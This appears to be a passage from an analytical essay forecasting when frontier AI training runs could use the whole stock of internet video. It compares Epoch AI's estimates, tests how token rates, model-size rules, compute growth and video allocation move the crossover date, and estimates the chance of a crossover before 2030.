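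The high estimate of the data is about 50 times the low one. Because compute scales with the square of the data, the high estimate of compute is more than 2,000 times the low one. If frontier training compute grows fourfold each year, frontier runs would pass the lower limit at the end of 2028 and the upper limit in late 2034.

In the base case, training a compute-optimal model on all internet video takes 1.5e30 FLOP, well inside Epoch AI's range. The top of that range is much higher, mainly because Epoch AI counts ten passes over the data as if each pass were new data. In its worked example of the high end, about 2.4 quadrillion tokens remain after filtering. Training a compute-optimal model on one pass over them would take 1.7e30 FLOP, almost the same as the base case.

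The two calculations also agree about 2030. A compute-optimal run of 2e29 FLOP, the size Epoch AI considered feasible by then, would use about 820 trillion tokens. Even if all of them were video, they would make up only 36% of the video stock at 258 tokens per second. Epoch AI concluded that power and chips would probably limit runs before data did. Runs in the base case are also still too small in 2030 to use all the video.

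This agreement only weakly supports the forecast, because both calculations use the same costing rule and similar counts of YouTube videos. Their token rates differ a lot. At Epoch AI's central guess of 22 tokens per second, its 10 trillion seconds of video become 220 trillion tokens. Training a compute-optimal model on those tokens would take only 1.5e28 FLOP. Base-case training runs reach that size in December 2027, more than three years before the base-case crossover date.

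Epoch AI also wrote that adding images and video would allow training runs ten times larger than text alone would, but the increase seems smaller when calculated from its central figures. Images and video add about 440 trillion tokens to 500 trillion tokens of text, which multiplies the total by 1.9 and the size of the run by about 3.5.

The crossover date also depends on the ratio of tokens to parameters. Epoch AI noted that sparse models might use up the available data at a tenth of the compute or less, but left this out of its estimate. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the data needs of very sparse models, puts the best ratio at 240 tokens per active parameter for a model that uses one in 32 of its parameters at a time. At that ratio, a run of 4e27 FLOP would use 400 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same number of tokens would be enough for a run with 12 times the compute.

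Applying the ratio of 240 to all internet video cuts the compute needed to 1.3e29 FLOP and brings the base-case crossover to mid-2029. The ratio comes from text, so using it for video is a guess, but it shows that Epoch AI's lower limit could be too high.

Epoch AI says in its later report *AI 2030* that finding enough data for training runs in 2030 may be hard, but that synthetic and multimodal data should solve the problem. The video arithmetic supports this. A compute-optimal run of 1e29 FLOP would use about 580 trillion tokens. If the public stock of text supplied 300 trillion of them, about 12% of internet video could supply the rest.

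### Mistakes that change the date

The fourfold annual growth in the size of training runs already includes the effect of better chips. Multiplying it by the 1.49-fold annual growth in price-performance counts that effect twice. Runs would then grow almost sixfold a year, and the compute-optimal crossover for all the video would come at the start of 2030 instead of April 2031.

A forecast can also go wrong by applying a token rate for understanding video to a model that generates it. At 70 tokens per second of video, a compute-optimal model could train on the full stock from June 2029 in the base case. A generator that works on 256×256 video at 24 frames per second might need 768 tokens per second, 11 times as many. Under the compute-optimal rule, that takes 120 times the compute and moves the date to late 2032. This estimate covers only low-resolution video and leaves out the extra attention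 compute for long clips.

The compute needed to generate a video for a user doesn't affect the crossover date. A diffusion model may process the same tokens many times while it removes the noise, but it does this after training.

Another mistake is to calculate the date as if video gets all of a frontier run's compute, and then present it as the date for a run that gives video a fifth. That run has to be five times as large, which takes another 14 months if compute grows fourfold a year. The compute-optimal date for all the video therefore moves from April 2031 to June 2032. The scenarios' dates already account for their allocations, so adjusting them again would make them too late.

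Under the compute-optimal rule, training on a tenth of the video takes a hundredth of the compute, because the model shrinks along with the data. Simply dividing the 1.5e30 FLOP by ten would give a date of August 2029 for the 10% share, about 20 months too late.

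## Which assumptions move the date most

The assumption about model size moves the date most. Switching from a model with 100 billion active parameters to one whose size grows with its training data delays the base-case date for all internet video by about five years, from March 2026 to April 2031. Video resolution can matter just as much, and the amount of video online matters less than either.

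### One input at a time

When the compute used in frontier runs grows fourfold a year, multiplying the compute needed by some factor moves the date by ln(factor) ÷ ln 4 years. A tenfold change in the token rate or in the share of video therefore moves it by 1.7 years under the fixed-size rule and 3.3 years under the compute-optimal rule, which squares the factor. Giving video a quarter of the run's compute quadruples the total compute needed under either rule, which adds one year.

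The table changes one input at a time and shows how many years the date for all internet video moves. A plus sign means a later date.

| Change from the base case | Fixed-size rule | Compute-optimal rule |
|---|---|---|
| High-definition video, 10,800 tokens per second | +2.7 | +5.4 |
| 10% of the video instead of all of it | −1.7 | −3.3 |
| Runs grow 2.5-fold a year | +0.4 | +3.0 |
| Largest run is only 1e26 FLOP at the end of 2026 | +2.7 | +2.7 |
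| 40 trillion seconds of video | +1.1 | +2.2 |
| Video gets 5% of the run | +2.2 | +2.2 |
| 70 tokens per second | −0.9 | −1.9 |
| 768 tokens per second | +0.8 | +1.6 |
| Video gets 20% of the run | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| 100 tokens per parameter instead of 20 | Not applicable | −1.2 |
| 450 billion active parameters | +1.1 | Not applicable |
| Runs grow fivefold a year | −0.1 | −0.8 |

The order of the assumptions depends partly on how much each input can plausibly vary. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) ran a similar test, moving one input between its extremes while holding the rest constant. Hardware efficiency and run length had little effect on the forecast because each was uncertain by a factor of only 3 to 10. Investment in the largest run was uncertain by a factor of about 300 in 2030.

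### Growth matters more for distant dates

Slower growth lengthens every wait by the same percentage, because the crossover formula divides by the logarithm of yearly growth. Reducing growth from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year lengthens the wait by 51%, which adds four months to a nine-month wait and three years to a wait of almost six years.

| Growth of runs per year | All video, fixed-size rule | 10% of video, compute-optimal rule | All video, compute-optimal rule |
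|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | February 2026 | August 2027 | June 2030 |
| Fourfold | March 2026 | About the start of 2028 | April 2031 |
| Threefold | May 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| 2.5-fold | August 2026 | March 2029 | April 2034 |

Slower growth also makes errors in the other assumptions move the date further. At 2.5-fold growth a year, a tenfold error in the token rate moves the date by 2.5 years under the fixed-size rule and 5 years under the compute-optimal rule.

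A late slowdown in compute growth could delay the distant dates even more. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't keep rising at its current pace, because a frontier training system would cost about $770 billion by 2030. Compute growth would then fall to the rate at which chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. If training runs followed the base case until the end of 2028 and then grew at that rate, the compute-optimal date for all the video would move from April 2031 to mid-2038. The date for a tenth of the video would not change, because it falls before the slowdown.

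One commenter on the essay thinks 1.4-fold is too pessimistic, because chip factories would keep expanding even if funding grew more slowly. The commenter's figure of about 1.56-fold gives a date of early 2036.

### A lower starting point

An error in the starting point moves every date by the same amount. The base case assumes a frontier run of 4e27 FLOP at the end of 2026. If the true figure were 1e26, a fortieth of that, every date would be about 2.7 years later. The fixed-size date for all the video would be November 2028, and the compute-optimal dates would be August 2030 for a tenth of the video and the end of 2033 for all of it.

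That case is more a test of the arithmetic than a likely scenario, since Anthropic's figure of 1e26 doesn't cover all of its models and Grok 4 had probably used five times as much a year earlier. Vladimir Nesov's guess of 1.5e27 for Anthropic's postponed run, in his reply to backslashN, is a more useful low estimate. Using it delays the base-case dates by only eight or nine months if fourfold growth continues from there.

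Extrapolating from two uncertain runs is unreliable, though. Growth from 5e26 FLOP in mid-2025 to 1.5e27 in January 2027 is only 2.1-fold a year. At that rate, the compute-optimal date for all the video is mid-2036. If Grok 4 used half as much compute as Epoch AI estimated, growth since then has been 3.3-fold a year and the date is late 2032, almost four years earlier. The date moves earlier because a smaller past run makes the recent trend steeper.

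### Measurements and definitions

Better data could settle some of these inputs. Researchers can count videos more carefully, and Omdia could explain why its figure for running time grew so little while its video count doubled. Developers already know how large their training runs are, but they usually keep the figure secret for competitive reasons. According to IT之家, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that publishing his company's figure would hurt it competitively. A few more disclosures like his would greatly reduce the uncertainty in the starting point and the growth rate.

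Measurement can't settle what counts as "most" video or what resolution a model should see. Pham and colleagues separate resolution from real progress in compression by dividing the number of tokens in a clip by its total number of pixels across all frames. Their TrackTok tokenizer uses 128 tokens for 16 frames of 128×128 pixels, or one token for every 2,048 pixels. The fixed grid with blocks of 16×16 pixels and 8 frames has the same ratio.

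At that level of compression, going from 128×128 to 1280×720 video raises the token rate from 192 to 10,800 per second. This moves the date by 2.9 years under the fixed-size rule and 5.8 years under the compute-optimal rule.

The costing rule depends partly on experimental results and partly on developers' choices. Experiments can show which model size gives the lowest loss, but the size a developer chooses also depends on how heavily people will use the model. Epoch AI reports that language model developers turned to smaller models trained on more data after demand for chatbots took off around early 2023. Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 both came in a 70-billion-parameter version, but the Llama 3 version took far more compute to train.

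If people used video models heavily, developers would have the same reason to keep them small, which would move the date closer to the one calculated for a fixed-size model. A company that wanted one very capable model for its own research would have less reason to keep it small.

### Inputs that move together

Changing one input at a time assumes that the others stay put, and several of them probably won't.

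Compression and model size are the clearest example of linked assumptions, because tokens that carry more information can be harder to predict. *DC-SAE* (2026) describes the same trade-off for image tokenizers. Suppose a new tokenizer halves the number of tokens, but the model has to be 30% larger to predict them equally well. Compute then falls by 35% instead of 50%, and a fixed-size date comes forward by less than four months instead of six.

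The evidence on this is mixed. The results in *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* suggest that strong compression might favor smaller models in very large runs. If the best model size depends on the footage, as Limisiewicz and colleagues' results for text imply, the token rate has only half the effect it has under the compute-optimal rule.

Run size and the video allocation are also likely to rise together. If run size grows quickly, developers use up the stock of text sooner and have more reason to train on video. If it grows slowly, they still have enough text and little need for other data. The range of possible dates therefore extends both earlier and later than a calculation with independent inputs would suggest.

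Epoch AI also notes that heavy investment in AI might speed up chip improvement, which might in turn shorten training runs. Its projections leave out this possibility. The two effects on the size of a run partly cancel.

### The chance of a crossover before 2030

A simulation can combine these uncertainties by drawing a random value for every input, checking whether the run is large enough by January 1, 2030, and repeating this thousands of times. Epoch AI used this kind of random sampling to estimate when training runs would reach their longest sensible length.

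The inputs only multiply each other, so if we assume each one follows a lognormal distribution, the sum of their logarithms follows a bell curve and we can calculate the chance exactly. In a lognormal distribution, a value more than twice the median is as likely as one less than half the median. The ranges below are judgments based on the evidence for each input.

| Input | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
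| Largest run in January 2027 | 2e27 FLOP | 6.7e26 to 6e27 |
| Growth of runs per year after that | Threefold | Twofold to 4.5-fold |
| Seconds of video in 2030 | 15 trillion | 9 to 25 trillion |
| Tokens per second in 2030 | 150 | 30 to 750 |
| Video allocation | 16% | 5% to 50% |

Training on all the video under the compute-optimal rule, with the whole run spent on it, requires a median of 1.5e30 FLOP. The median run at the start of 2030 is 2e27 × 3³, or 5.4e28 FLOP, which is too small by a factor of 28, or 1.45 powers of ten. In the same units, the standard deviations are 0.29 for the starting run, 0.32 for three years of growth, 0.85 for the token rate and 0.27 for the stock. The last two are doubled because the rule squares those inputs. The combined standard deviation is √(0.29² + 0.32² + 0.85² + 0.27²), or about 0.99. A crossover by the start of 2030 therefore needs inputs about 1.46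 standard deviations more favorable than the median, which has a 7% chance.

The same calculation gives these chances of a crossover before 2030:

| Video and costing rule | Whole run spent on video | Uncertain allocation |
|---|---|---|
| All, 100 billion active parameters | Over 99% | 88% |
| All, 100 tokens per parameter | 22% | 7% |
| All, 20 tokens per parameter | 7% | Under 2% |
| 10%, 100 billion active parameters | Over 99% | Over 99% |
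| 10%, 100 tokens per parameter | 90% | 67% |
| 10%, 20 tokens per parameter | 71% | 40% |

The differences between rows are much more trustworthy than the percentages, which depend heavily on the chosen ranges. The 7% in the third row assumes a median of 150 tokens per second, and it becomes 21% with a median of 70 or 3% with a median of 258. If the median growth of runs is also fourfold a year, the 21% rises to 34%. The figures for a model of fixed size also depend on that size. With 450 billion active parameters, the 88% falls to 58%.

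Almost three-quarters of the variance in the worked example comes from the token rate. The 7% is mostly the chance that developers will need very few tokens, in which case the rule also gives a much smaller model. The 7% may be too high, because the best model size may depend on the footage rather than the number of tokens. If it does, and the developer chooses the size that the rule gives at 258 tokens per second, the chance drops below 1%. The chance for a tenth of the video falls only from 71% to 68%.

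### What would change the forecast

The table lists some observations that should move the base-case dates for all internet video.

| Observation | Fixed-size rule | Compute-optimal rule |
|---|---|---|
| The largest run by June 2027 turns out to be 1e27 FLOP | 17 months later | 17 months later |
| The first run of 1e28 FLOP comes in mid-2029, and growth stays that slow | 7 months later | About 5 years later |
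| Models need five frames per second, at 258 tokens each | 14 months later | 2.3 years later |
| A tokenizer matches today's best quality with half the tokens | 6 months earlier | 1 year earlier |
| Large experiments favor 240 tokens per parameter | No change | 1.8 years earlier |

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a public forecasting question, covers part of the first row. It asks whether anyone will publish a model trained with at least 1e27 FLOP before June 1, 2027. The organizers will rely on developers' statements first and Epoch AI's estimates second. A "yes" would be weak evidence for the base case, because the base case passed 1e27 at the start of 2026 and reaches 7e27 by the deadline. A "no" could mean that nobody had enough information to estimate the compute, so it should count for less than a developer's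 own figure.

The date of the first 1e28 FLOP training run would be a better test of growth. Epoch AI expected that run in 2027 in an aggressive scenario, 2028 in a median one and 2029 in a conservative one. The base case puts it in August 2027. If the run came in mid-2029 and fourfold growth then resumed, the delay under the compute-optimal rule would be just under two years instead of five.

A pause at one company should delay the date by months at most, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Dario Amodei wrote in a passage StanislavKrym quotes. A longer delay would require a limit that binds all of them.

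If a large experiment found that models learn nearly everything useful from the best tenth of internet video, the date for the full stock would matter much less. The date for that tenth is 20 months earlier under the fixed-size rule and 3.3 years earlier under the compute-optimal rule. Evidence that video improves a general-purpose model would affect the date by increasing the share of a training run that developers give to video. If a forecast assumes a 20% share and developers give video 40%, the forecast date should move six months earlier.

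Stronger models alone shouldn't change the forecast. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even without much larger training runs. If that happens and training compute barely grows, the dates that depend on larger runs should move later.
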